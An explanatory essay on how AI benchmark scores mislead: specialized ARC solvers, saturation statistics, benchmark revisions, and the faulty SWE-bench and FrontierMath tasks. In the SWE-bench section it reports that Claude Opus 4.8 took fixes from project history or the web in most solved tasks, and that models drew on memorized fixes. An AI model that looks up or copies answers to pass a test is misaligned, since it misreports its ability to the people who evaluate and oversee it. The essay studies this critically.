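TRM scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1, compared with 16% for DeepSeek-R1, a language model with 671 billion parameters. It also did far better on very hard Sudokus and large mazes, where DeepSeek-R1 solved none. But Jolicoeur-Martineau trained separate networks for these tests, and the design that did best on Sudoku, with 87%, solved no mazes. TRM also can't answer questions or write programs, which DeepSeek-R1 can do.

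*Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues, 2025) examined how a released copy of TRM gets its score on the 400 public tasks. The model scored 40% under the official procedure, which has the network answer 1,000 altered versions of each puzzle and takes the most common answer, but 29% with a single answer per puzzle. The system also uses an identification number for each puzzle, and its score fell to zero when the researchers replaced these numbers with blank or random ones.

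The zero is less damning than it sounds. In HRM, from which TRM developed, the network receives only the new grid and the puzzle's number. During training, it links that number to what it has learned from the solved examples. If TRM works the same way, removing the number is like hiding the examples from a person. ARC Prize found a more serious limitation in HRM, which cannot attempt a puzzle until it has trained on that puzzle's examples.

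mvakde estimates that TRM also stores more than 100 million trained values to link numbers to rules, and calls the figure of seven million misleading. By that count, TRM is still tiny compared with a commercial language model, but part of it works more like a lookup table.

Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes the strongest of these systems. The IT company trained a 75-million-parameter model from scratch on ARC-related data, and training and testing together took a little over four hours on one graphics processor. The model cannot read or write words, because its vocabulary has only 14 symbols, made up of ten colours and four markers for things like the end of a row. These are the company's own figures, and there is no semi-private result to compare them with.

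Progress on ARC-AGI-1 doesn't necessarily carry over to ARC-AGI-2 in these small solvers. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) describes a successor to TRM that gained 5.4 points on ARC-AGI-1, reaching 50.0%, but only half a point on ARC-AGI-2, reaching 8.3%. Combining eight copies of Cognizant's model raised its ARC-AGI-2 score to about 22%, still far below the score of a single copy on ARC-AGI-1. The leading commercial models have passed 90% on ARC-AGI-2, so either they have an ability that the small solvers lack, or they have had much more training on similar puzzles.

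### The same number from different kinds of system

Cognizant's small model scored about 76% on the public ARC-AGI-1 tasks, and o3-preview scored 75.7% on the harder semi-private set with six attempts per task. Even if the small model had scored 76% on the semi-private set, the two results would mean very different things.

A general model's score is useful mainly for what it suggests about other tasks. People cared about o3-preview's result because the same model could also do mathematics and write software, so a gain on unfamiliar puzzles might carry over to unfamiliar problems in those fields. Cognizant's model only solves the puzzles, so its gain can't carry over in this way. Its score shows that a well-designed small network can solve coloured-grid puzzles cheaply, which is a useful finding about ARC but very little evidence about the general state of AI.

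The difference is one of degree. A large model that has practised on millions of ARC-style puzzles can still do everything else it could do before, but its ARC score is weaker evidence of those other abilities, as Cognizant's is. The released o3 is therefore better evidence of a general gain than o3-preview, even though it scored lower.

ARC Prize tries to deal with specialization by limiting the commercial models on its main leaderboard to those from companies that earn more than $10 million a month from their services. It reasons that customers push these companies to build models that are good at many things. The policy keeps out commercial models that can only solve grids, but a large company can still add grid puzzles to the training of a general model, and the publicity around ARC scores gives it a reason to do so.

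### Code that passes tests and code that people accept

A score can also overstate ability even when the system hasn't seen the tasks or practised on close copies, because automatic marking may measure only part of what people want. In 2025, METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, had Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 real tasks from large open-source projects. In *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation*, METR reported that the agent's code passed the developers' tests 38% of the time, but manual review found that none of it was ready to use as it stood. Common problems were missing tests and poor formatting or code quality.

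That was a small study of a model from early 2025. In 2026 METR published a larger one, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*. Maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into a project, reviewed AI-written fixes for bugs from SWE-bench Verified. METR estimated that maintainers would reject roughly half of the fixes that had passed the automatic tests, even after allowing for inconsistency in their judgements. The agents could not revise their work after feedback, as a human contributor would, so the result may understate how useful they are in practice.

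These studies show that a score of 80% on SWE-bench Verified doesn't mean an agent can do 80% of a maintainer's work, but they don't show that the gains in scores are illusory. If maintainers had always rejected half of the passing fixes, a doubled score would still mean twice as many acceptable fixes. The trend would mislead only if the share they accept changed, for example because companies trained agents to pass automatic tests at the expense of readable code. Separately, some SWE-bench tasks are faulty or have leaked, which also affects the scores.

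### Whether broad practice counts as progress

If developers can make a model reliable at any kind of task by generating enough examples and checking the answers, that is a powerful ability, even if the gains come from practice. A customer who needs a bug fixed doesn't care whether the agent reasons from first principles or has seen thousands of similar bugs. Much human expertise also comes from practice on similar cases.

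ARC Prize accepts much of this. It wrote in its review of 2025 that reasoning models had changed benchmarking "in a way which reflects real progress", because they can handle tasks further from their training data than earlier models could. Practice on generated puzzles works this well only because the models can now learn a general method from them. Even mvakde, who thinks companies are training for the benchmarks, expects language models to keep improving with more data and computation.

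The reply is strongest for programming, where practice tasks resemble work that people will pay for, so training on them can make a coding agent more useful. It is weaker for ARC, because rearranging coloured grids has no practical use. The puzzles were valuable as a test of how a system handles unfamiliar problems, and the same training method can make ARC scores less informative by making the puzzles familiar.

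The reason a score rises also affects what people can predict from it. If the cause is practice, the next fields to improve should be those with ample data and checkable answers, as ARC Prize expects. If the cause is a general gain in ability, improvement should also appear in fields where nobody has prepared the model, including those where answers are hard to check. Tests in such fields would best show which is happening, though they are also the hardest to mark.

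## Saturation: when a version stops telling models apart

Scores on a fixed test can rise only to a maximum, whether through practice or a general gain in ability. In the podcast *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, Epoch AI staff estimate that most benchmarks stay useful for a few months and very good ones for a year or two. After that, new scores are little help in judging which model is better or how much models have improved.

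Researchers don't agree on when a benchmark is saturated. Some say it happens when models match human performance, others when scores reach a fixed ceiling, and others when scores no longer separate the best models.

### Where the three definitions disagree

Human performance is the easiest standard to explain, but it depends on which people one picks. On ARC-AGI-2, the average tester scored 60%, while ARC Prize credits its human panel with 100%. Gemini 3 Deep Think and Claude Opus 4.6 both beat the average tester in February 2026, so the benchmark was saturated by that standard. Yet their scores still differed by about ten points or more, and later models reached around 95%.

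A fixed ceiling has a different problem, which is that full marks may be out of reach. Suppose the answer key to a test of 1,000 questions is wrong on 50 of them. A system that answers every question correctly scores 95%, so a model at 94% has about one point left to gain, not the six it appears to have. Wei, an AI researcher who has built several benchmarks, describes a real case in *Successful language model evals*. Wei had long used Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, but stopped when GPT-4 became so accurate that where it disagreed with the key, it was more often right.

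Epoch AI estimated that 5–10% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified were flawed, which would put its true ceiling at 90–95%. OpenAI has since reported faults in many of the tasks that models often fail. A score well above the true ceiling is suspicious, because a model is unlikely to reproduce mistakes in the answer key unless it has seen them.

A very large test, however, can still distinguish models that score near 100%. With 10,000 sound questions, chance alone would hardly ever produce a gap between 99.0% and 99.5%. Retiring every benchmark when scores reach 95% would therefore discard this one too early.

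Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, use the third definition and add a condition. They call a benchmark saturated when its scores no longer reliably separate the top models and the best score is close to the highest anyone can expect. If the top models are bunched well below that level, they call the benchmark stagnated, because a new kind of model might spread the scores out again. ARC-AGI-1 was in roughly this state before reasoning models arrived.

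### How large a gap has to be

Whether a test can separate two models depends on how many tasks it has. If a model solves a share *s* of *n* tasks, its score would vary somewhat on another set of tasks of the same kind. The standard error measures the typical size of this variation. For the difference between two models' scores it is:

$$SE_{\Delta} \approx \sqrt{\frac{s_1(1-s_1)}{n} + \frac{s_2(1-s_2)}{n}}$$

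On a 400-task benchmark, the difference between scores of 90% and 92% has a standard error of about 2.0 points. The gap is therefore about one standard error, which could easily be luck. The difference between 40% and 50% has a standard error of 3.5 points, so that gap is nearly three standard errors and probably real. Researchers usually want a gap of about two standard errors, which would require some 1,600 tasks for 90% against 92%. Wei recommends at least 1,000 tasks for any benchmark, and ARC-AGI-2's semi-private set has 120.

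On a test with 43 tasks, each task is worth 2.3 points. Two models scoring around 80% would have to differ by about seven tasks for the gap to reach two standard errors.

Progress also becomes harder to see as scores approach the top. Suppose each new model makes half as many mistakes as the last, on the same 400 tasks:

| Old score | New score | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 90% | 4.0 |
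| 90% | 95% | 2.7 |
| 95% | 97.5% | 1.9 |
| 97.5% | 98.75% | 1.3 |

Every row shows the same proportional improvement, but the test registers it clearly only in the first two.

The formula treats the two scores as independent, although both models answered the same tasks. Comparing the individual answers task by task gives a better test. At 90% and 92% on 400 tasks, the stronger model solves eight more than the weaker one. If it solved everything the weaker model did plus those eight, luck would be an unlikely explanation, since two equally good models would produce such a one-sided result less than 1 time in 100. If it instead solved 28 tasks that the weaker model missed, and missed 20 that the weaker model solved, the difference could easily be luck. Readers can't distinguish these cases on leaderboards that publish only totals.

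### An index for 60 benchmarks

To measure saturation across the field, Akhtar and colleagues reviewed 61 reports that AI companies issued between January 2022 and November 2025, and found 190 benchmarks. They kept those that were text-only, appeared in at least five reports and had clear rules and adequate score data, then added some from other sources to fill gaps, for a final sample of 60. Twenty-three researchers recorded the properties of each benchmark, such as its age, size, languages and answer format.

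For each benchmark the authors calculate a saturation index in four steps:

1. Take the scores of the five best models.
2. Find the gap between the first and the fifth.
3. Divide the gap by its standard error. Call the result *R*.
4. Calculate $S = e^{-R^2}$, which is 1 when the five scores are identical and falls towards 0 as they spread out.

The paper calls an index of 0.7 or more high saturation and 0.9 or more very high. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the top five models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%. The paper puts the standard error at 3.4 points, so *R* is 0.30 and the index is 0.92.

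But the ordinary formula gives a standard error of only 0.7 points for those scores. The authors get a larger one because they replace the number of questions with its square root, treating 500 questions as about 22. Their reason is that the index would otherwise depend too heavily on test size. The choice has a large effect, as the last column of this table shows:

| Benchmark | Questions | Gap between first and fifth | Published index | Index with all questions counted |
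|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 points | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.77 | below 0.001 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 | 0.55 | below 0.001 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 | 0.22 | below 0.001 |

LiveCodeBench, a programming test, goes from highly saturated to hardly saturated. The authors' caution has some merit, because scores vary for reasons besides the choice of questions. Wei complains that GPQA results change with the wording of the prompt, and leaderboards mix different set-ups. But taking a square root is a crude way to allow for this, and it shrinks the largest tests most.

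It also makes the paper contradict itself. Akhtar and colleagues state that models are statistically indistinguishable when the gap between them is below 1.96 standard errors, which means any index above about 0.02. By that rule, even Humanity's Last Exam, a broad set of expert-written questions, fails to separate its top models, yet they cite it as a test that separates them well. They are probably right about the exam, but the support for that comes from the ordinary standard error.

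A second difficulty is that the index ignores half of the paper's own definition. The index uses the best score so far as the ceiling, so the best model is always at the ceiling and the index measures only how tightly the scores are bunched. LiveBench, whose makers regularly replace its questions, has the highest index in the table although its top models score only about 79%. The paper itself calls this stagnation. Scores may also bunch because the models are equally good, in which case even a perfect benchmark would give them equal scores.

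### Which properties go with saturation

By the published index, 29 of the 60 benchmarks are highly saturated, including 14 that are very highly saturated. Counting all the questions could only lower these numbers. They still fit the impression that benchmarks saturate quickly, since 43% of those less than two years old are already saturated.

The share rises to 55% for benchmarks more than five years old. The paper's abstract presents age as a main finding, but the authors acknowledge that the trend with age alone is modest and not statistically significant. Age and test size have the most consistent effects in a regression that also includes other properties, such as popularity, languages and answer format. The effect of size comes partly from the index's formula, because a larger test has a smaller standard error and therefore a lower index for the same gap.

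Most of the other properties matter little, or their effects are hard to separate from age. English-only tests are more often saturated than multilingual ones, but they are also 16 months older on average. Tests with known faults are also more saturated, and they are nearly two years older. Multiple-choice tests are no more saturated than those with free answers. Benchmarks written by experts seem to resist saturation better than crowdsourced ones of similar age. The study's example is ARC-AGI, which is now a weaker example because leading models have passed 90% on ARC-AGI-2. The study also treats ARC-AGI as one benchmark, although its versions differed greatly in difficulty.

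Surprisingly, Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between 52 public benchmarks and eight private ones, and concluded that hiding the questions does not prevent saturation. But eight private benchmarks are too few to rule out a protective effect. Even if only one of the eight had been saturated, compared with 28 of the 52 public ones, the difference would have just missed the usual 0.05 threshold in Fisher's exact test, a standard check for small counts (p ≈ 0.053).

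The conclusion is still plausible, because companies can learn what kind of question a private test contains, and models can get better at answering it. But benchmark makers keep questions private mainly to guard against leaks, not saturation. A private test on which models score 98% may be saturated and still have measured a real ability.

The paper lists other limits. Leaderboards are often outdated and inconsistent, the index works better for percentage scores than for vote-based ratings, and a single snapshot doesn't show whether a plateau will last.

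### The floor

A benchmark can also be too hard to separate models. If every system scores near zero, a much better one may look no different from the rest. Suppose one model can solve 0.1% of a certain kind of task and its successor can solve 0.5%. On a 400-task test, the first would solve fewer than one task on average and the second about two. The successor's success rate is five times as high, but few people would notice. Even a model that scores zero out of 400 could have a true success rate as high as about 0.75%.

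The arithmetic in the table of halved mistakes also applies to doubled scores near zero. On 400 tasks, a rise from 10% to 20% is 4.0 standard errors, but a rise from 1.25% to 2.5% is only 1.3. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 were near zero in the spring of 2026, when Claude Opus 4.6 led Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview by 0.50% to 0.40%, a gap too small to show which model was better.

The saturation index doesn't distinguish scores clustered near 0% from scores clustered near 100%. Five models that score between 0% and 1% on 400 tasks get an index of 0.82, which counts as high saturation, even though they fail nearly every task. If all five score exactly zero, the formula divides zero by zero.

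### Press's advice and the case against it

According to *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026), Ofir Press, one of the creators of SWE-bench, recommends that leading models score between 0.1% and 10% on a benchmark at launch. He considers a benchmark already obsolete if the best model starts at 80%. He even suggests a "-200%" mindset, which means making the questions so hard that models would still score zero if they became three times as good.

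Many designers want to leave headroom. *AutoBencher* (2024), a method for generating test sets automatically, makes difficulty one of its three criteria for a good benchmark. The others are that the subject is important and that the test reveals differences between models that earlier tests missed. Konwinski (2024), in *ai benchmarks should be like unit tests*, argues that tests should cover skills that AI still lacks, because visible failure draws researchers to the problem. His example is SWE-bench, where the top two systems then scored 12.5% and 3.8%. Both scores were low, but the gap between them would have exceeded four standard errors even with only 400 tasks.

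That example supports the upper end of Press's range much better than the lower end. At 0.1%, a model solves one task in a thousand. At "-200%", neither the model nor its successor solves any, so for a time the scores can't show whether the field is making progress. Product teams have different needs from people who use public leaderboards, but both need results they can act on. El Filali and Bedar give the opposite advice to teams testing their own products, recommending that they start early with small, imperfect tests, because changes to a young system tend to have effects large enough for even a rough test to detect.

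A low starting score can also be an artifact of how the makers chose the questions. *What does your benchmark actually measure?*, a post by shash42, a researcher who builds such tests, gives the example of a designer who runs a strong model on a set of questions and keeps only the 30% it gets wrong. The benchmark launches with that model at 0%. If the model's mistakes were random, it would score 70% when run again, and so would a new model of the same ability. The new model's score would look like a breakthrough even though it was no better than the old one. Real mistakes are not random, so the effect is usually smaller. ARC-AGI-2's designers also filtered out solved tasks, but models continued to score in the low single digits for months, so chance can't have played much part in their failures.

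shash42 proposes a different target. Designers should try to raise scores on their own test by every easy means before releasing it, then close the shortcuts they find. A benchmark that starts at 20% and resists this treatment may last longer than one that starts at 2% and gives way to a better prompt.

A few well-known tests give this view mixed support. The best model in the original MATH paper scored 6.9% in 2021, and scores took about four years to reach 99%. GPQA started much higher, at 39% for GPT-4, and lasted about two years. But ARC-AGI-2 started at about 3% and passed 90% within 16 months, and ARC-AGI-3 started below 1% and passed 60% in less than six. Progress was faster in later years, so the comparison isn't fair to the ARC benchmarks, but it shows that scores can rise quickly even from a very low start. Akhtar and colleagues recorded the best score in each benchmark's original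 paper but left it out of their regression. Including it might have allowed a proper test of Press's advice.

### Why harder tasks cost more

Even designers who accept Press's advice may lack the resources to follow it. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) presents an economic model in which a task is most informative when its difficulty matches the ability of the leading models, since they all solve much easier tasks and all fail much harder ones. Leaks and targeted training reduce a task's value further. As models improve, the useful tasks are increasingly the hardest ones in the set, and once models master those too, someone has to write harder ones.

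Esposito and Zhang argue that hiring more people isn't enough to produce harder questions. The writer has to know the subject at the highest level, guess what models will still find difficult, and supply an answer that others can verify, sometimes in areas where experts disagree. Checking becomes harder for the same reason. Once a model is more reliable than the answer key, as Wei found with GPT-4, only people more reliable than the model can correct it.

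They therefore assume that the cost of a task rises faster and faster with its difficulty. The conclusion that benchmarks become ever more expensive to replace follows almost automatically from this assumption. They also present data on more than a thousand professionals from micro1, a company that supplies expert labour to AI developers, as evidence that such judgement commands a premium. The company has a commercial interest in that conclusion, though the conclusion is unsurprising.

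ARC is a partial counterexample. The model uses a single scale of difficulty for people and AI, but ARC's designers looked for tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI, so members of the public could check them. This kept the checking cheap, but the overall cost still rose once ARC Prize moved from static grids to games.

Esposito and Zhang also expect too little investment in good tests, because a benchmark's maker pays for it while governments, customers and rival companies benefit from the information. They recommend public or partly public funding for tests with secret questions and open procedures.

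### Which starting scores suit which purpose

For a benchmark meant to anticipate shifts, a starting score between about 1% and 5% is a reasonable target. It is low enough to show that current models mostly lack the ability and to make a sudden rise stand out. With several hundred tasks, it is also high enough to include a few successes, which show what kind of system is starting to solve them. A starting score of exactly zero makes sense for a benchmark meant to signal the first solved task, provided that no model could solve one by luck. In either case, the makers still have to write down what they expect to raise the score, because a low score doesn't show that.

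A benchmark meant for tracking progress works better if the best model scores between about 10% and 40% at release. Weaker and older models then get measurable scores too, so researchers can see a trend instead of a single nonzero score, and at least 60 points remain for later models. Press would consider the upper part of this range wasteful, and a test that starts there may need replacing sooner, but it produces usable measurements from the first day.

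A benchmark can combine the two by reporting scores for easier and harder tasks separately, but each score is then less precise because it is based on fewer tasks. The difference between scores of 40% and 50% is nearly three standard errors on 400 tasks, but only two within one group if the tasks are split into two groups of 200.

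## How new versions are made

A benchmark's makers may revise it because models have mastered it, because models have been trained on its tasks, or because some of its answers are wrong. They tend to call the result a new version whatever the reason, and people often plot its scores on the same chart as the old ones. Whether the scores are comparable depends on how much of the old test the makers kept.

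### Four kinds of revision

| Revision | What stays the same | Can old and new scores be compared? |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting faulty tasks | The ability tested and most of the tasks | Yes, once testers re-mark or rerun the corrected tasks |
| Replacing exposed tasks | The kind of task and its intended difficulty | Only if someone confirms that the difficulty is equal |
| Adding harder tasks of the same kind | The format and the ability tested | Not directly: the same models have to take both versions |
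| Changing the ability tested | Little besides the name and the purpose | No |

Corrections disrupt a series of scores less than other revisions do. In January 2026 Epoch AI corrected two questions in Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, one had a faulty marking program, so staff could re-mark the answers that models had already given. The other question was itself wrong, so the old answers were unusable. Epoch AI put the corrected question to every model that had scored above 10% on Tier 4, and two solved it. The adjusted scores are comparable as long as no weaker model would have solved it, which seems safe to assume.

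Exposed tasks are ones that models may have seen in training. *GPT-6 Astra*, an article by the consultancy noze on OpenAI's launch tables, gives an example from cybersecurity. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench but 39% on a benchmark rebuilt without historical vulnerabilities (publicly known weaknesses in old software). The 61-point drop could be due to exposure, harder new tasks, or both. Testing a model whose training ended before the old vulnerabilities became public could help separate the two effects.

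ARC-AGI-2 is an example of harder tasks of the same kind, since it kept the coloured grids but required longer chains of rules. Makers often repair a test while making it harder, which makes scores on the two versions even harder to compare. Gabor's *Every Benchmark is Broken* quotes the makers of Terminal-Bench 2.0 calling it harder and better verified than its predecessor. Harder tasks lower scores and repairs usually raise them, so a model could score the same on both versions because two large changes cancelled out.

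ARC-AGI-3 replaced the grids of ARC-AGI-2 with games, which test a different ability, so a lower score on ARC-AGI-3 doesn't mean that a model has got worse.

### A bridge between two versions

Testers can connect two versions by running the same models on both. Suppose version 1 of a benchmark has 400 tasks and version 2 has 400 harder ones of the same kind. Alder, an invented model from last year, scored 70% on version 1. Birch, this year's model, scores 50% on version 2. On a chart that joins these two results, AI seems to have got worse, so the testers run each model on the version it missed:

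| Model | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Alder | 70% | 30% |
| Birch | 85% | 50% |

The 20-point fall now splits into two parts:

$$50 - 70 = \underbrace{(30 - 70)}_{\text{new tasks: } -40} + \underbrace{(50 - 30)}_{\text{new model: } +20}$$

Alder's score fell 40 points on the harder tasks in version 2, where Birch scored 20 points higher than Alder. The same net change of −20 can be calculated by changing the model first. Birch scored 15 points higher than Alder on version 1, and its own score fell 35 points on version 2. This attributes 15 points to the new model instead of 20. Birch had less room to improve on the easier version, and with 400 tasks each gain has a standard error of about three points, so the two gains may not really differ. Both figures are valid, so a careful report would give both.

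The same procedure can reveal leaks. Suppose instead that version 2 replaces exposed tasks and aims at equal difficulty. Alder's training ended before version 1 came out, so it can't have seen either set. It scores 70% on the old tasks and 69% on the new ones, so the two sets are evidently about equally hard. Birch scores 85% and 72%. Its lead over Alder shrinks from 15 points to three, which suggests that most of the lead came from exposure to the old tasks.

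Scores from an old and a new version of a benchmark can be reliably linked only if both are run with the same harness. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that the institute upgraded its scaffold, software environments and token limits for that test in February 2026, and that scores improved significantly although the tasks had not changed. Epoch AI reran the most important models and now shows only the newer results by default. Smaller differences in setup can also affect scores. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports that one model's result on GPQA-Diamond, a subset of the GPQA science questions, ranged from 74% to 80% depending on the configuration.

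The models used to compare the two versions also need scores well away from 0% and 100% on both. If a model fails everything on version 2, testers can't tell from its score how much harder that version is. Testers should run the comparison while the older models are still available, since companies eventually withdraw them.

### SWE-bench: a test that needed repair from the start

SWE-bench was built from bugs reported in 12 open-source Python projects, along with the developers' fixes and the tests they wrote for those fixes. A model gets the bug report and the code but not the tests. It passes if its change makes the failing tests succeed without breaking any others. The web framework Django accounts for 850 of the 2,294 tasks (Willison, 2026, *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*). The best model in the original October 2023 paper solved 1.96% of the tasks.

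By August 2024 the top agents had reached 20% on SWE-bench, and OpenAI suspected the test was understating their ability. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes a task in which a program ignores one of its settings. To pass, a model had to make the program issue a warning with the exact wording the developers had agreed on in a discussion the model couldn't see.

With help from SWE-bench's makers, OpenAI had 93 software developers review 1,699 of the benchmark's tasks. Three developers separately rated each task on a scale from 0 to 3, and OpenAI excluded any task that received even one rating of 2 or more for a vague description or an unfair test. This removed 68.3% of the tasks. The 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from the remainder.

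OpenAI then compared the original set with Verified using the same model. GPT-4o, in the scaffold that suited it best, scored 16% on the original and 33.2% on Verified, so the 17-point difference came from the tasks. To check whether the reviewers had removed impossible tasks or just hard ones, OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long a developer would need for them. Scores had risen within each group, most clearly among the quicker tasks, whereas they would have stayed the same if the reviewers had only shifted the mix towards easy tasks.

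The published figures also allow a rough check on how strict the reviewers were. Verified contains nearly all the tasks that survived the review. If GPT-4o solved 33.2% of the surviving 31.7%, those tasks account for about 10.5 of the 16 percentage points it scored on the full set. The other 5.5 would have come from rejected tasks, which means it solved about 8% of them. GPT-4o therefore failed most of the rejected tasks, but some were solvable, and OpenAI itself said the filter was probably overzealous.

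Verified became the standard coding test for new models. Progress then slowed, and the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% over six months. On 23 February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it would stop reporting scores on the test. At least six engineers had reviewed each of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 runs, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of those tasks. The most common fault was a test that requires a detail the bug report doesn't mention. In one task, the tests look for a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails.

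The faulty tasks make up about 82 of the benchmark's 500, or 16%. The 59.4% figure is higher because OpenAI chose to check tasks that a strong model tended to fail. If all of the faulty tasks were impossible, a perfect programmer would score about 84%, only three points above the record. This largely explains why progress had slowed.

OpenAI also found contamination. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. On one of them, its reasoning used information from Django's release notes about a new option that the tests required but the task description did not. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per task. Each reproduced parts of some original fixes or task descriptions from memory. The company concluded that higher scores on Verified no longer reflected meaningful gains in real programming. The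 evidence does not fully support that conclusion, because it shows that models have memorized certain tasks but not how many points this adds to their scores. Still, a difference of a point or two near the top could easily come from memory.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, a benchmark by the data company Scale AI. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), reports that it has 731 public tasks in four programming languages. Pro serves as a new version of SWE-bench, with new and harder tasks of the same kind, though it isn't strictly one because different people made it. OpenAI's table for GPT-5.2 lists scores for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 on both tests. Both models scored about 25 points lower on Pro, and GPT-5.2 scored four or five points higher than GPT-5.1 on each test.

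OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score on the new test's public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026 the company estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and retracted its recommendation of the test. An automatic filter had flagged 286 suspicious tasks. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, confirmed that 200 of them were broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. A separate review by five engineers per task confirmed 249, or 34.1%.

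A model can score 80% on a benchmark that is 30% broken partly because some faults raise scores. The engineers thought that the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark was tests that barely check the requested feature, which an incomplete fix can pass. A task with a vague description may also be unfair but still solvable, since a model can guess what the tests check.

Models also looked up the answers. Hyrax (2026), a software vendor's blog, reports on an audit by Cursor, which makes a coding tool. Claude Opus 4.8 had taken the fix from the project's stored history or from the web in 63% of the tasks it solved. When Cursor blocked both sources, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, so it could evidently solve about three-quarters of those tasks without the answer. Still, 14 points is more than many new models gain over their predecessors. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models,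 had already dropped the test because of such copying, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

SWE-bench scores rose from 1.96% to 80% across three different tests and with changing scaffolds, so they can't be plotted as a single trend. On an easier subset called SWE-bench Lite, GPT-4's score ranged from 2.7% to 28.3% depending on its scaffold. Coding ability clearly improved a great deal, but it is much harder to tell from these scores when progress sped up.

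### FrontierMath: a correction in the middle of a climb

FrontierMath consists of original mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. Tiers 1 to 3 range from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and Tier 4 is research mathematics. Expert mathematicians reviewed every problem. Epoch AI initially estimated from second reviews of a random sample that about 1 problem in 20 contained an error.

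That was far too optimistic. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Version 2 followed on 12 June. According to the change log in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), staff corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350. In Tier 4, they corrected 12 and removed seven.

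These are the main Tier 4 scores before and after the correction:

| Model | Version | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Best model at launch, July 2025 | 1 | about 5% |
| GPT-5 Pro | 1 | 13% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 1 | 31% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 1 | 38% |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | 2 | 88% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 2 | 97.6% |

The version 1 figures come from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. Epoch did not use the same harness even for all of these, because its software kept timing out on GPT-5.2 Pro and staff ran that model by hand on the ChatGPT website. Astra's score of 97.6% means it solved 40 of the 41 private problems.

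The largest increase in the table, from 38% to 88%, coincides with the change from version 1 to version 2. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that models ranked similarly on version 2 but all scored higher. Part of the increase therefore comes from the correction, and the published counts allow a rough estimate of how much. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 18 of the 48 private problems in version 1, but only about 30 of the 48 were sound. If all 18 were sound, it had already solved about 60% of the sound problems and would presumably have scored near 60% on version 2. About 20 points of the increase would then be due to the correction and about 30 to the newer model.

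For Tiers 1 to 3, the same estimate gives a very different result. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50%, or about 145 of 290 problems, when only around 170 were sound. If all the problems it solved were sound, it solved roughly 85% of the sound ones, close to Fable 5's 87% on version 2. By this estimate, almost all of the apparent 37-point rise came from Epoch AI's corrections to the benchmark, though anyone who saw only the two headline scores could have taken it for a breakthrough in mathematics. The assumption is a strong one, because faulty problems aren't always unsolvable. If GPT-5.4 Pro solved some of them, more of the rise would be due to Fable 5.

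The errors also affected an earlier attempt to predict how high scores could go. In the GPT-5 period, Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* combined more than a hundred runs of different models and counted a problem as solved if any run had solved it. Epoch AI expected the total to level off below 70% and attributed this to the limits of the models of the time. The benchmark's many faulty problems must have been at least part of the reason.

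### From known answers to unsolved problems

With scores near 100%, Epoch AI could have added a harder Tier 5 to *FrontierMath*, but few people could have written it. Epoch AI had already begun to use unsolved problems, in a pilot set called Open Problems. Professional mathematicians had tried and failed to solve them, and Epoch AI chose problems with a reasonable chance of requiring what people would recognize as new ideas.

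Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) followed on 1 September. The mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems, and Thomas Bloom, who catalogues them, picked 68 that he thought both significant and difficult. To solve one, a model must prove or disprove the statement in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) tested five models with a budget of $300 per problem. Each had one attempt and up to 72 hours of working time.

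Astra solved two of the 68 problems (3%), and the other four models solved none. In looser trials with bigger budgets and repeated attempts, Astra solved five, at a total cost of more than $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the main run. It solved one of the five in all six attempts but another in only one of three, so results from a single attempt per problem depend a good deal on luck.

Astra's 97.6% on Tier 4 and its 3% here date from the same month. The lower score doesn't undermine the higher one, because the task has changed in two ways. A model must now find a result that nobody knows and also write it in Lean, which can be a huge job in itself. When an OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem, its proof was 18 pages long and the Lean version was 1.2 million lines. A model that had a correct idea but ran out of money while writing it up would score zero.

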